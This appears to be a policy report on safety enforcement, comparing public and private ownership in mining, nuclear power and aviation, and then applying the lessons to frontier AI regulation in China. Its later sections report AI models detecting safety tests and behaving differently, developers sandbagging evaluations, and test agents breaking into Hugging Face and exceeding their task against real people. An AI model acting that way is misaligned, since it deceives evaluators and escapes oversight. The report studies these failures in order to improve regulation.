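The staff figures are for budgeted posts. The Office of Senator Kaine (2026) put the actual number of employees at 1,409 in a February letter. As the coal industry shrinks, the burden eases there, but not in quarries and metal mines, which are far more numerous.

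In March 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, listed 33 Mine Safety and Health Administration field offices for lease termination. Inspectors from those offices had done almost 17,000 inspections the year before, according to the Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2025). The administration kept the offices open after protests by miners, unions and lawmakers of both parties, as EHN's *Coal miners push back against federal safety rollbacks and force reversal* reports. Congress also rejected a proposed 10 per cent budget cut for 2026. The administration has asked for the same cut for 2027, and in June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a budget that reduces funding for worker-protection agencies, according to Poydock's *Republican budget worsens underfunding of worker protection agencies* (2026).

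Routine mine inspections have held up better than others because the law requires them. MSHA reports completing nearly all its compulsory inspections in 2025, although that measure excludes visits to mines that were idle or refused entry. Bloomberg Government's *Mine office closures conflict with order to produce more coal* reports that an earlier audit found 176 mines that had gone at least two years without an inspection. The law does not require inspections aimed at the worst mines, and these fell by 75 per cent in the administration's first five months. Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Issues No Pattern of Violations Notices in Annual Screening* (2026) reports that in October 2026 MSHA announced that, for the third year running, no mine had a pattern of violations. This may be because mines improved or because inspectors detected fewer of their violations.

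The government has also loosened some rules and penalties:

- MSHA has not enforced a 2024 limit on silica dust, and in November 2026 it proposed a looser version, according to Myers (2026), in *As black lung disease surges, the Trump administration proposes ‘deregulatory’ protections*.
- It issued five final rules that month to remove requirements it considers out of date, and maintains that miners lose no protection, as EHS Today's *5 Final Rules Issued for Mine Safety* (2026) reports.
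- In July 2025 OSHA raised the discount on fines for firms with 11 to 25 workers from 60 to 70 per cent. The maximum fine for one serious violation, $16,550, now comes to about $5,000 for such a firm.
- OSHA made no inflation increase in its fines for 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Hawaii OSHA Keeps Penalty Levels Unchanged for 2026* (2026).

No official investigation appears to have attributed a coal death to the cuts. The closest case is the Rolling Thunder mine in West Virginia, where a miner died in a flood in November 2025. Senators Mark Warner and Tim Kaine asked MSHA why it had not used a seismograph, which can help locate trapped miners, and whether staff shortages were affecting its work. Thirty-three American miners died in 2025, 27 per cent more than in 2024, but only eight were coal miners, and coal's death rate was slightly below its recent average. More coal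 miners have died in 2026, including one pinned by a machine underground (Occupational Health & Safety, *Coal Miner Dies After Being Pinned by Machinery*, 2026).

Death counts this small can't show whether the cuts made coal mining more dangerous. If the cuts had raised the risk by a quarter, the expected toll would rise from eight deaths to ten, but chance alone commonly changes the toll by about three. The Upper Big Branch mine also had years of violations before it exploded, so enforcement can lapse for a long time before a disaster happens.

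MSHA has stopped publishing some of its inspection data, according to Northey (2026) in *Miner's death prompts lawmaker questions about agency cuts*. This will make its work harder for outsiders to judge. In November 2026 the Labor Department's inspector general reported that OSHA was missing injury data from employers and that MSHA had still not carried out 2017 recommendations on mine rescue, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026). The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has also lost 19 per cent of its staff since the end of 2024, according to Newhouse (2026) in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*.

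## When the state owns the operator

American mine inspectors mostly police private companies, which can make money by skipping safety work. A government that owns a mine could forgo that profit, and so might run it more safely. Whether state ownership improves safety also matters for proposals that governments build frontier AI themselves. We can't tell from Chinese coal mining, because the big state mines that had fewer deaths than village pits also had better machines and more money. Other industries offer closer comparisons, and their public owners have some of the best and worst safety records in the world.

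### The arguments for and against

A private owner recovers money spent on safety only if it prevents losses the owner would otherwise have paid for. A state owner bears more of the loss. It pays for hospital beds and widows' pensions anyway, can borrow cheaply, and won't go bankrupt and leave others to pay for its sick workers, as American coal companies have done.

But public owners have budgets and output targets too, and these can put as much pressure on managers as a profit target. Public ownership also creates a self-regulation problem, because the same government runs a dangerous operation and supervises its safety. In the extreme case, one ministry does both. More often, the inspector works for a separate agency or another level of government, but still has only weak penalties to use. A fine on a public body takes money from the taxpayers the regulator serves, and no regulator can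 credibly threaten to close a city's only water supply.

In 1977, the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal doubted that a government could regulate itself. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, soon provided an example. It lost a court case over a dam that threatened an endangered fish, then won an exemption from Congress.

### Public and private sites under the same rules

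*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) uses this reasoning to predict that public bodies will break rules more often than private firms. Their managers must ask politicians for the money to comply, and they lose no customers or share value if they don't. The paper also predicts that regulators will punish public bodies less, because public bodies are more likely to win an appeal.

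The study tested the predictions on American power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and on 4,277 water utilities under the drinking-water law from 2010 to 2013. The estimates adjust for factors including each site's past record, the state it is in, and local incomes.

| Outcome | Public sites compared with private ones | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking air rules in a given year | 9 per cent more likely | Unlikely |
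| Being a high-priority violator of air rules | 20 per cent more likely | Unlikely |
| Breaches of drinking-water health rules | 14 per cent more | Unlikely |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29 per cent more | Unlikely |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1 per cent less likely | Easily |
| A fine after an air violation | 20 per cent less likely | Unlikely |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 per cent less likely | Possibly |

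The gap in testing and reporting is the most informative, because a dirty river can cause a health violation at a well-run utility but can't stop its staff from taking samples. The other gaps are small in absolute terms. In a typical year, the share of plants and hospitals that broke the air rules was about one percentage point higher among public ones than private ones. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the comparison to all large air polluters, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky warned against drawing simplistic conclusions. The study also covers pollution, not accidents, and most of the public sites belonged to local governments, which had a separate state or federal regulator.

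Evidence from nuclear power is more closely related to accidents. Starting in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent power producers. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at the others and found that safety improved after the sales while the reactors generated more electricity. *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman 2014) concludes a little more cautiously that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

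This is weak evidence against state ownership because most of the sellers were already private. The state of New York sold two reactors, but the typical seller was an investor-owned utility whose prices the government set. The sales changed the reward for running well. A price-regulated utility could often recover the cost of a shutdown from its customers, while a reactor selling into a competitive market earns nothing when it stops. An incident that closes the plant is therefore expensive for its new owner. A coal mine has the opposite incentive, since draining gas delays production and ignoring it usually causes no loss that day. The same federal regulator also supervised the reactors before and after the sales, so the result doesn't show what profit-seeking owners would do without that supervision.

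### Weapons plants with no outside regulator

For decades, the American plants that made nuclear weapons had no independent safety regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission built the bombs, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated both. In 1974, Congress gave the promotion of nuclear power to one agency and its safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Rothwell 1992, *Can Nuclear Power Compete*). The weapons plants went to the agency that promoted nuclear power, which soon became part of the Department of Energy, and the new commission had no authority over most of them.

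The U.S. Department of Energy set the nuclear safety rules for its weapons plants, paid contractors to run them and judged the contractors' performance. It also argued that the hazardous-waste law didn't apply to the plants, until a federal court in Tennessee ruled against it in 1984. In 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant near Denver. Its contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. That same year the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not fine the department for past pollution at another plant, and Congress then changed the law to let states impose such fines for hazardous waste.

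Cleaning up the weapons plants will cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the government has paid more than $20 billion in compensation and medical bills to sick workers. Private chemical companies also dumped waste in the 1950s, and the arms race would have put pressure on any regulator. But secrecy and self-regulation let the practices at the weapons plants last longer. In 1988 Congress created an outside safety board that can inspect the plants and publish recommendations but can't issue fines.

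### Chernobyl

The Soviet Union owned, designed, ran and supervised its power reactors. After reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, Soviet officials blamed the plant's staff, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers largely accepted their account. Two Soviet committees later described design faults that this account had left out, and the advisers shifted their emphasis towards the design in the agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

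Water cooled the reactor and absorbed some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. When more water boiled into steam, the reaction could speed up, which boiled more water. To shut the reactor down, operators lowered rods that absorb neutrons into the core, but a length of graphite hung below most of them. When a fully raised rod came down, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly sped up the reaction there. The rods took 18 seconds to go in fully. On the night of the accident the staff had raised nearly all of them, so the emergency shutdown probably added the final surge of power.

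Engineers had discovered the rod problem at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, but nobody corrected it. An accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad in 1975 had also exposed weaknesses, but the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had happened or why.

The official who should have insisted on changes had little power to do so. Until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. In 1975 it approved a safety report for the part of the plant that included reactor 4. Because the report listed none of the design's several breaches of the safety regulations, nobody worked out how to compensate for them.

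Public ownership had not removed the pressure to economise either. The reactor responded so strongly to steam partly because its designers wanted to burn more of the fuel. They also left some protective settings for operators to switch by hand, because automatic switching would have shut the reactor down more often. The international advisers concluded that the regulatory regime was "unable to counter pressures for production". They still thought the operators had acted badly, above all by changing a test plan on the spot.

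The chairman of the later Soviet inquiry told Nuclear Engineering International that his superior at the state regulator had approved the investigation but warned that it could have serious political consequences.

### British coal after 1947

The best evidence that public ownership improves safety comes from British mining. On 1 January 1947 the new National Coal Board took over more than 1,400 mines. The death rates below come from ministers' answers to Parliament in Hansard (1942), Hansard (1950), Hansard (1964) and Hansard (1988).

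| Years | Who ran the mines | Deaths per 100,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1923–32 | Private owners | 105 |
| 1933–41 | Private owners | 112 |
| 1945–46 | Private owners under government control | 76 |
| 1947 | National Coal Board | 85 |
| 1949 | National Coal Board | 61 |
| 1957–63 | National Coal Board | 48 |
| 1970–74 | National Coal Board | 25 |
| 1978–83 | National Coal Board | 18 |

The death rate did not improve during two decades under private owners, then fell by three-quarters under the Coal Board. The rise in 1947 is misleading because it came from explosions, including one that killed 104 men at Whitehaven. Underground deaths from all other causes fell that year (Hansard, 1948).

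The historian Jim Phillips calculates in *Economic Direction and Generational Change in Twentieth Century Britain* (2017) that the death rate per shift in Scottish coal mines roughly halved between the 1930s and 1949–58. He attributes the fall to joint regulation, in which the union had a say in safety, and his book chapter *Changing Communities and Collieries* calls nationalisation an "unambiguous success" on deaths. His explanation fits the American finding that union mines had fewer deaths. But a comparison that starts in the 1930s credits the Coal Board with improvements made before it existed.

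Fatal accidents in the mines fell by about a third during the war, from 925 in 1941 to 623 in 1944 (Hansard, 1945). The government took control of the mines' operations in 1942 but left them in private hands, so the drop may be evidence for state direction without ownership. It at least suggests that something other than the 1947 takeover was making the mines safer.

Mechanisation is harder to separate from ownership. The Coal Board spread cutting machines across the coalfields, and the National Coal Mining Museum's *By the People* (2024) argues that private owners could never have raised the capital to try so many. If so, public ownership saved lives partly through mechanisation. But American mines mechanised under private ownership, and their death rate also fell by about three-quarters between 1945–46 and 1978–83, from roughly 225 per 100,000 to about 50. British mines were much safer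 throughout, but that was already true before 1947.

After privatisation in 1994 the death rate became erratic. The union-linked magazine Hazards reports one death in the first six years of the 2000s, followed by six years in which the rate exceeded 47 per 100,000. By then Britain had so few miners that a few deaths could change the rate sharply.

### The deaths the Coal Board didn't count

The Coal Board did much worse with hazards that the accident figures did not count. Mechanical cutters raised more dust, and Phillips notes that the board was slow to acknowledge the lung disease that private owners had deliberately obscured. In *Reinvention or Renewal*, Johnston and McIvor find that the board spent money on protecting miners from dust but kept many of the old policies.

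On 21 October 1966 a tip of colliery waste slid down a hillside at Aberfan in South Wales and buried a primary school. It killed 144 people, 109 of them children at the school. The state-owned National Coal Board had put the tip on top of springs that appear on ordinary government maps, and the tips there had slid twice before. *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath* (McLean, 2009) describes how a public inquiry blamed the board entirely. The board had no policy on tips and had spent days denying that one of the earlier slides had happened.

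The board's chairman, Lord Robens, offered to resign but also settled the wording of the minister's letter refusing the offer. Ministers believed that only Robens could shrink the coal industry without huge strikes. A contractor offered to clear the remaining tips for a fifth of the board's price. The Ministry of Power, which sponsored the board, advised against accepting, partly because the coal he recovered would undercut the board's own. The government then took £150,000 from the victims' charitable fund to help pay for the work. Nobody at the board was prosecuted, dismissed or demoted, according to Times Higher Education's *It's not too late to say sorry*.

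The law set almost no standards for tip safety, which The Spectator (1967) called one of the most surprising disclosures of the Aberfan inquiry. The disaster did not count as a notifiable accident because no colliery workers died. The owner was making its tunnels safer, but nobody was checking its waste heaps.

### The US Navy's reactors

The US Navy has run nuclear reactors since 1955 and reports no reactor accident in more than 7,000 reactor-years. Some of the record is secret, but a serious release of radiation would be hard to hide in foreign ports such as Yokosuka, where Japan takes its own measurements. The *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board after its reactor shut down and left the submarine without enough power to reach the surface. The Navy concluded that a pipe had probably leaked, and it tightened its checks on hulls and piping.

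No civilian agency licenses the US Navy's reactors, so on paper the Navy regulates itself. But Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme from 1949 to 1982, held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, and fleet commanders under time pressure could not overrule him. His office controlled design, training and operating rules. Its representatives in the shipyards reported to headquarters instead of to the yard. Examiners test each crew regularly, and a captain whose crew fails can lose the command. The programme's director now serves for eight years, longer than most admirals stay in a post, which makes it harder to remove a director for being inconvenient.

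The Soviet navy also owned its reactors and had a far worse record. In 1961, a cooling failure on the submarine K-19 killed eight of its crew within weeks, and in 1985 a refuelling accident near Vladivostok killed ten people.

### China's airlines

Until the 1980s a single Chinese agency, the Civil Aviation Administration, flew the country's airliners and set their safety rules. It then split off the airlines, which expanded faster than they could train people. A crash near Guilin in 1992 killed 141 people, and another near Xi'an in 1994 killed 160.

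The agency responded by restraining growth, modeling its new rules on American ones and accepting training help from the US regulator and Boeing. In 2002 it gave up its remaining control of the big airlines, although the state still owned them. After a crash in 2010 killed 44 people, Chinese airlines had no fatal airliner crash for nearly 12 years, while passenger numbers more than doubled. That period ended in March 2022, when a China Eastern jet crashed with 132 people on board.

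The state owned the main airlines before and after this improvement, so ownership can't explain it. Newer aircraft explain some of it, since flying became safer almost everywhere. The airlines also faced outside scrutiny that Chinese mines did not. International rules entitle the country that designed an aircraft to take part in investigating a crash, and foreign regulators can bar an unsafe airline from their airports.

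### What separates the good records from the bad

Some public owners run safe operations, perhaps because an independent inspector checks them, people can count their failures, and their leaders lose something when accidents happen.

| Case | Inspector who could stop the work | Countable failures | Leaders who lost from accidents | Safety record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US weapons plants before 1988 | No | No | Rarely | Poor |
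| Soviet power reactors | In name | No | Plant managers, not designers | Poor |
| British mines, accidents | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Much improved |
| British mines, dust and tips | Hardly | No | No | Poor |
| US naval reactors | Yes, inside the Navy | Yes, as minor faults | Yes | Good |
| Chinese airlines since the 1990s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Good |

These are well-known cases, not a representative sample, and some entries are debatable. Still, whether failures can be counted matches the safety records best. Airliner crashes are public, and ministers had to tell Parliament how many miners had died. For years there were no such figures for dust disease or buried waste. Reactor explosions are too rare for a count to be useful, so the Navy makes crews report and analyse small faults. The Soviet nuclear industry had warnings in 1975 and 1983, but no system that forced anyone to act on them.

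Counting deaths improves safety only if the people embarrassed by the count can't alter it. Chinese provinces had precise limits on coal mine deaths, and some of their officials underreported the totals. Officials can't hide deaths in an airliner crash this way because the passenger list shows who was aboard.

Punishing leaders matters less than it might seem. Deaths in British mines continued to fall under Lord Robens, who kept his job after the Aberfan disaster. Soviet courts jailed the director of the Chernobyl plant, but nobody stood trial for the reactor's design, so the courts punished people who could not have fixed the control rods.

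An inspector's formal independence is also a poor guide to safety. American water utilities have an outside regulator, yet publicly owned ones break more rules than private ones. The Navy's examiners belong to the Navy, but they can keep a ship from operating, and they answer to a chain of command that the ship's own superiors don't control.

Inspectors matter most where safety can't be measured by counting, and there they also need some independence from the industry. British mine inspectors in 1966 had mostly worked their way up through the pits, and McLean argues that they shared the outlook of the people they inspected. McLean prefers the model of the Railway Inspectorate, which from the 1840s recruited engineers from outside the railways, most of them retired from the army.

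## What carries over from mines and chemical plants to frontier AI

Public owners ran dangerous industries best where outsiders could count the failures. Nobody yet has a good way to count the failures of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some analysts instead use industrial accidents to predict where AI will go wrong, and they usually name China.

### The case that China is more accident-prone

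In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the danger of AI accidents is most severe in China. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Drexel and Kelley attributed this optimism to censorship. American disasters stay in the news and lead to new rules, they wrote, while the Communist Party suppresses news of accidents and falsifies death tolls. As a result, they argued, the public never learns to worry and business owners get away with taking risks, a pattern they called "disaster amnesia".

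They add that a country trying to catch up usually takes more risks than the leader. In the 1990s China rushed into the commercial satellite business, and in 1996 one of its rockets crashed into a town. Officials then make accidents worse by hiding bad news to protect their careers. The government covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months.

Drexel and Kelley answer two objections. The first is that China regulates AI more than the United States does, and they reply that most Chinese rules protect the Party and help Chinese companies compete. The second is that Chinese models lag behind, and they reply that developers can copy or steal advanced models and strip out the safety features. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a later CNAS report that Drexel co-wrote, repeats their conclusion and refers to the "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China.

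### How well the industrial record supports it

The argument that bad news gets hidden has the most support. In the mine cover-ups that Yang and colleagues collected, local officials took part most often after the deadliest accidents. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley points out that Chinese whistleblowers have essentially no protection. An engineer who saw a dangerous model would have reason to keep quiet.

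The claim that China does not learn from disasters is much weaker. Its coal mines and airlines have become far safer. Drexel and Kelley also list Chinese disasters without a matching American list, which would include Upper Big Branch, Deepwater Horizon and the 737 MAX crashes. They do not adjust for how much dangerous work each country does.

The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* reports that Chinese optimism about AI has lasted, although the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* finds that some Chinese elites worry about jobs and safety. Kelley concedes in the interview that optimism alone does not make China more dangerous.

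The known AI incidents aren't specific to China either. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). American companies are also likely to encounter new dangers first. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

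The lack of known AI incidents in China is poor evidence of safety, just as a low accident count would be in a coal province where half the mines reported nothing. Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited in a September 2026 column carried by Jewish World Review.

Weak safety practices are found at AI companies in different regions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to one company each from the United States (xAI), China (DeepSeek) and Europe (Mistral), and ranked Mistral last. The index grades companies, so it doesn't test Drexel and Kelley's claim that the Chinese government would handle a crisis badly.

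Another reply, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), contends that talk of an AI race with China serves to justify abandoning risk limits that engineers developed for nuclear power and defence. It cites Drexel and Kelley as an example, which is a little unfair because they urge American companies and the government to do more on safety. Still, readers who expect the accident to happen in China may see less need for caution at home.

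### Beijing's warnings about loss of control

Since 2023 Chinese leaders have spoken more openly about AI escaping human control. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI development to driving on a highway, where nobody can confidently accelerate without working brakes (China Daily). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping telling the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to restrain AI, reads such statements as signs that China is willing to coordinate.

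Specialists on Chinese policy are less sure. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Rebecca Arcesati calls the speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but doubts that he means what Western safety researchers mean by it. Xiaomeng Lu suggests in the same forum that Beijing treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, and became more cautious as they approached the frontier. If Lu is right, Drexel and Kelley described an attitude that was already likely to change. Daniel Remler of CNAS disagrees, and in *Red Lines* (2026) he calls China's AI rules an instrument of political control that is "not about safety in the Western sense".

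Government think tanks also disagree about how urgent the problem is. One under the industry ministry ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in a November 2025 report, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A deputy director at another warned of an AI "Chernobyl moment" in an opinion piece for Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of Global Times.

The record of China's coal mines is a reason to discount official speeches about safety. Beijing announced ambitious safety goals in January 2004, but the mines ran far beyond their safe capacity that year. Ding's comparison of safety to brakes is similarly ambiguous, since good brakes let a driver go faster. A Chinese regulator holding back a competitive model on safety grounds would be more convincing.

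### Five features that decide whether enforcement works

Enforcement depends less on a country's general reputation than on what inspectors can count, see and stop.

| Feature | Coal mines | Chemical plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable harm | Deaths every year | Deaths, but a few disasters dominate | No regular toll |
| Hazard an inspector can see | Mostly: gas, dust, bad ventilation | Partly: needs to know what is stored | Hardly: must test the model |
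| Number of sites | About 4,300 in China | About 12,000 high-hazard sites each in the EU and the US | About 15 leading developers worldwide |
| Ways to stage an inspection | False walls, moved sensors, warnings | False labels, paid assessors | Choosing what testers see; models that detect tests |
| Time from violation to disaster | Minutes to years | Often years | Unknown |

The main advantage in frontier AI is that there are few developers. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, by Concordia AI, describes a platform that tracks 15 leading developers worldwide, and Remler counts seven in China. If China moved 1 per cent of its 2019 central coal inspectors to AI, each of the seven could have a permanent team of four inspectors.

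But closing one of seven companies is a much less credible threat than closing one of thousands of mines. China could shut village pits because other mines replaced their coal. Leading AI developers know they would be hard to replace for a government that regards AI as essential to its economy and army.

Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One company's model may then run in thousands of places that no inspector visits. Regulators who find a hazard in such a model can't shut it down the way they could close a mine, because nobody can recall every downloaded copy.

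The hazard is also harder to see with AI. Mine inspectors can compare a methane reading with the agreed concentration at which the gas explodes. An AI inspector can count computer chips but cannot tell what a model will do by reading its billions of numerical settings. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* makes a similar point about arms control, where inspectors can count missiles but would struggle to discern everything an algorithm can do.

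Frontier AI has no equivalent of the yearly coal toll, so a death ceiling would have nothing to limit. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose 15 developers have each worked for four years, or 60 developer-years in total, without a catastrophe. If each had a 5 per cent chance of causing one each year, the probability of such a record would be 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent. The record therefore can't comfortably rule out a risk that high, which would mean a catastrophe somewhere in the industry about every 16 months on average.

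### Test scores

A regulator without a death count could use test scores instead. Testers ask a model to do something dangerous, such as break into a computer system, and record how often it succeeds. They also measure how often it refuses harmful requests.

Developers can influence both results. They can train a model on questions like those in the test, or submit a more cautious version than their customers get. If a high score for hacking ability would bring restrictions, they can also put little effort into drawing that ability out. Concordia notes that developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks. Results from outside testers may still put little pressure on anyone. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a Chinese state think tank tested 15 models from three companies in 2025 and found serious risks, but anonymised most of the results.

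A model may also make a test less reliable by detecting signs that it is being tested and changing its behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research found it in several Chinese models, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent on its measure, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. In *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, the biology software company LatchBio examined 2,544 runs of a newer Moonshot model. The model referred to the test set-up in about 61 per cent of them, against 28 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and sometimes discussed a "grader" that didn't exist.

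The two percentages measure different things. LatchBio counted references in the model's written reasoning, and a model that tries to please an imagined grader isn't necessarily hiding anything dangerous. The count would also have missed a model that detected the test but didn't write that down. This limit matters more as written reasoning becomes less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

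A model's test score can be misleading even if the model recognises only some tests. Suppose a model helps with 10 per cent of harmful requests in ordinary use, but detects 60 per cent of tests and refuses every harmful request in them. Testers will see it help in only 4 per cent of cases, so it will pass if the legal limit is 5 per cent. If the next version detects 90 per cent of tests, its score will improve to 1 per cent although it is just as dangerous.

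In a mine, somebody has to telephone the crews to warn them of an inspection, but an AI model that detects tests could change its behaviour without human help, and its developer may not know. Testers could compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of ordinary use, as Chinese investigators compared sensor curves with video at Yangjiazhai, but they would need access to records that the developer controls.

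Testing can also cause harm. Chernobyl's reactor 4 exploded during a test. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AI agents that AISI was testing for hacking ability went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access and added live monitoring.

### Incident reports and safeguards

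Regulators could count incidents instead, including near misses in which a model did something forbidden but caused no harm. The US Navy does this with small reactor faults. Incident counts would cover ordinary use, which test scores miss, but companies could easily suppress them. A mine can't easily hide a death from the miner's family, but if an AI agent strays outside its permitted network, the only record may be in the company's logs.

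A low incident count is also ambiguous. Ranking AI developers by incidents would punish the honest ones, just as ranking American mines by reported injuries would punish union mines. A ceiling on incidents would be worse, because a company could meet it by looking less hard for them. The count is more useful if companies can report incidents without penalty but face heavy penalties for concealing them.

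A regulator could also check safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, protection against model theft, and a tested way to shut the model down. An inspector can verify some of these directly. But a developer can install a filter that catches only the examples on the inspector's list or, like the Gaomi chemical plant, fix many small faults and leave a serious one.

Open-weight models pose a harder problem. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but appeared to resist manipulation better than other Chinese open-weight models. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can still get around its safeguards, so an accurate inspection of the developer's own service could reveal little about the safety of downloaded copies.

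The Huanqiu piece proposes combining company tests with outside retests, spot checks by regulators and compulsory filing for major models. This would make cheating harder, because a developer would have to keep several sets of results consistent. The Gujarat audit trial suggests that outside testers would report more honestly if developers neither chose nor paid them.

### How far to trust the analogy with coal

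The findings about how people respond to incentives carry over best. Managers falsify records when accurate ones would stop production, and assessors favor whoever pays them. Researchers have found both behaviors in several industries and under different governments, so there is little reason to expect AI companies to be exempt.

The size of China's improvement in mine safety does not carry over to frontier AI. Perhaps half of it came from closing small mines, and the large mines that replaced them were safer. In frontier AI, the largest companies build the most capable models, which may also be the most dangerous. Merging small developers into big ones would make supervision easier but would not remove the main hazard.

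Chinese regulators also knew what to require of mines, because engineers had understood gas drainage and ventilation for generations. The state's task was to make owners pay for them. Nobody has an equally dependable method for making a highly capable model safe, so even strict enforcement of current best practice could leave a large risk.

Coal regulators could also learn from thousands of accidents a year, most of them small. An expert quoted in The Economist's *Artificial intelligence revives a cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) says real momentum usually follows a tragic accident, as it did after Bhopal and Chernobyl. AI regulators who want to act before one happens will have to learn from near misses, most of which only the companies can see.

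## Enforcing frontier AI safety in China

Since August 2023, companies have had to file a chatbot or image generator with the government, along with test results, before offering it to the public in mainland China. But the tests mostly cover what a model writes. For severe risks, such as AI-run cyberattacks or a model escaping human control, China has a good deal of guidance but very few penalties.

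### Who can give orders

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is also a Party office, has the most direct power over AI developers. It issued the 2023 rules on generative AI with six other bodies, and it shares its authority with several of them.

| Body | Main powers over an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Accepting or rejecting filings, ordering corrections, suspending services |
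| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Licensing internet businesses, writing labelling rules with the CAC, building safety benchmarks |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Rules on ethics review, export lists |
| Ministry of Public Security | Cybercrime investigations, inspections and fines for network operators |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export licences |
| Provincial cyberspace offices | First review of filings, registration of apps built on filed models |

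The provincial offices belong to provincial Party committees, so they resemble coal's local inspectors more than its central ones.

China's national bodies differ on whether to put control or speed first. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) places the CAC and the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, on the side of control. It places the state planning agency and the industry ministry on the side of speed, because they carry out "AI+", a State Council programme to spread AI through the economy. The programme aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Lee concedes that the line between the two camps is blurred. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the industry ministry is also behind a planned safety benchmark for large models.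 The ministry would then be promoting AI while helping to set its safety standards, the same kind of conflict faced by the American agency that both sold oil leases and inspected the rigs.

### Filing a model before release

A company that wants to launch a model goes through four steps:

1. The company works out whether the rules cover it. They apply to public services that could shape opinion or mobilise people, which takes in most chatbots. Internal research and tools for a company's own staff generally fall outside, according to AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, a guide for foreign developers.
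2. The company tests the model, or hires an assessor to do it, and writes a report. The compliance vendor Tech Jack Solutions lists what it needs: at least 10,000 banned keywords, 2,000 test questions, and two more sets of 500 prompts, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer.
3. The company applies through its provincial cyberspace office, which reviews the file and usually questions the model through a test account.
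4. The CAC decides, and publishes the name of each service it accepts.

An app that only calls a model someone else has filed needs a shorter registration with the provincial office. A developer who changes the model's weights will probably need a full filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*

By 31 October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China had accepted 1,245 generative AI services and local offices had registered 955 apps, according to the agency's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The agency accepted 133 of those services in September and October, about two a day. At that pace, officials can hardly be studying each model in depth.

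A company whose model fails can't lawfully launch it to the public. In practice it retrains the model or adds filters, then applies again. The CAC's notices list only the services it has accepted, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. After launch, regulators can order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend a service.

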